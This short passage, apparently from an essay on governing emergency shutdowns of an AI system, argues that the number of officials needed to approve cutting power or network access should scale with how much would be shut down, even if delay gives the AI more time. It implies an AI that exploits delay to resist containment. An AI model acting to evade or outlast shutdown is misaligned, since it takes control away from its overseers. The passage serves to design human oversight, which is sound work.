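The number of approvals should therefore depend on how much the order would shut down. A single engineer could have authority to isolate one building for a few hours, since a mistake would do little harm and be easy to reverse. Cutting off a region should require several officials, even if the delay gives the AI more time.
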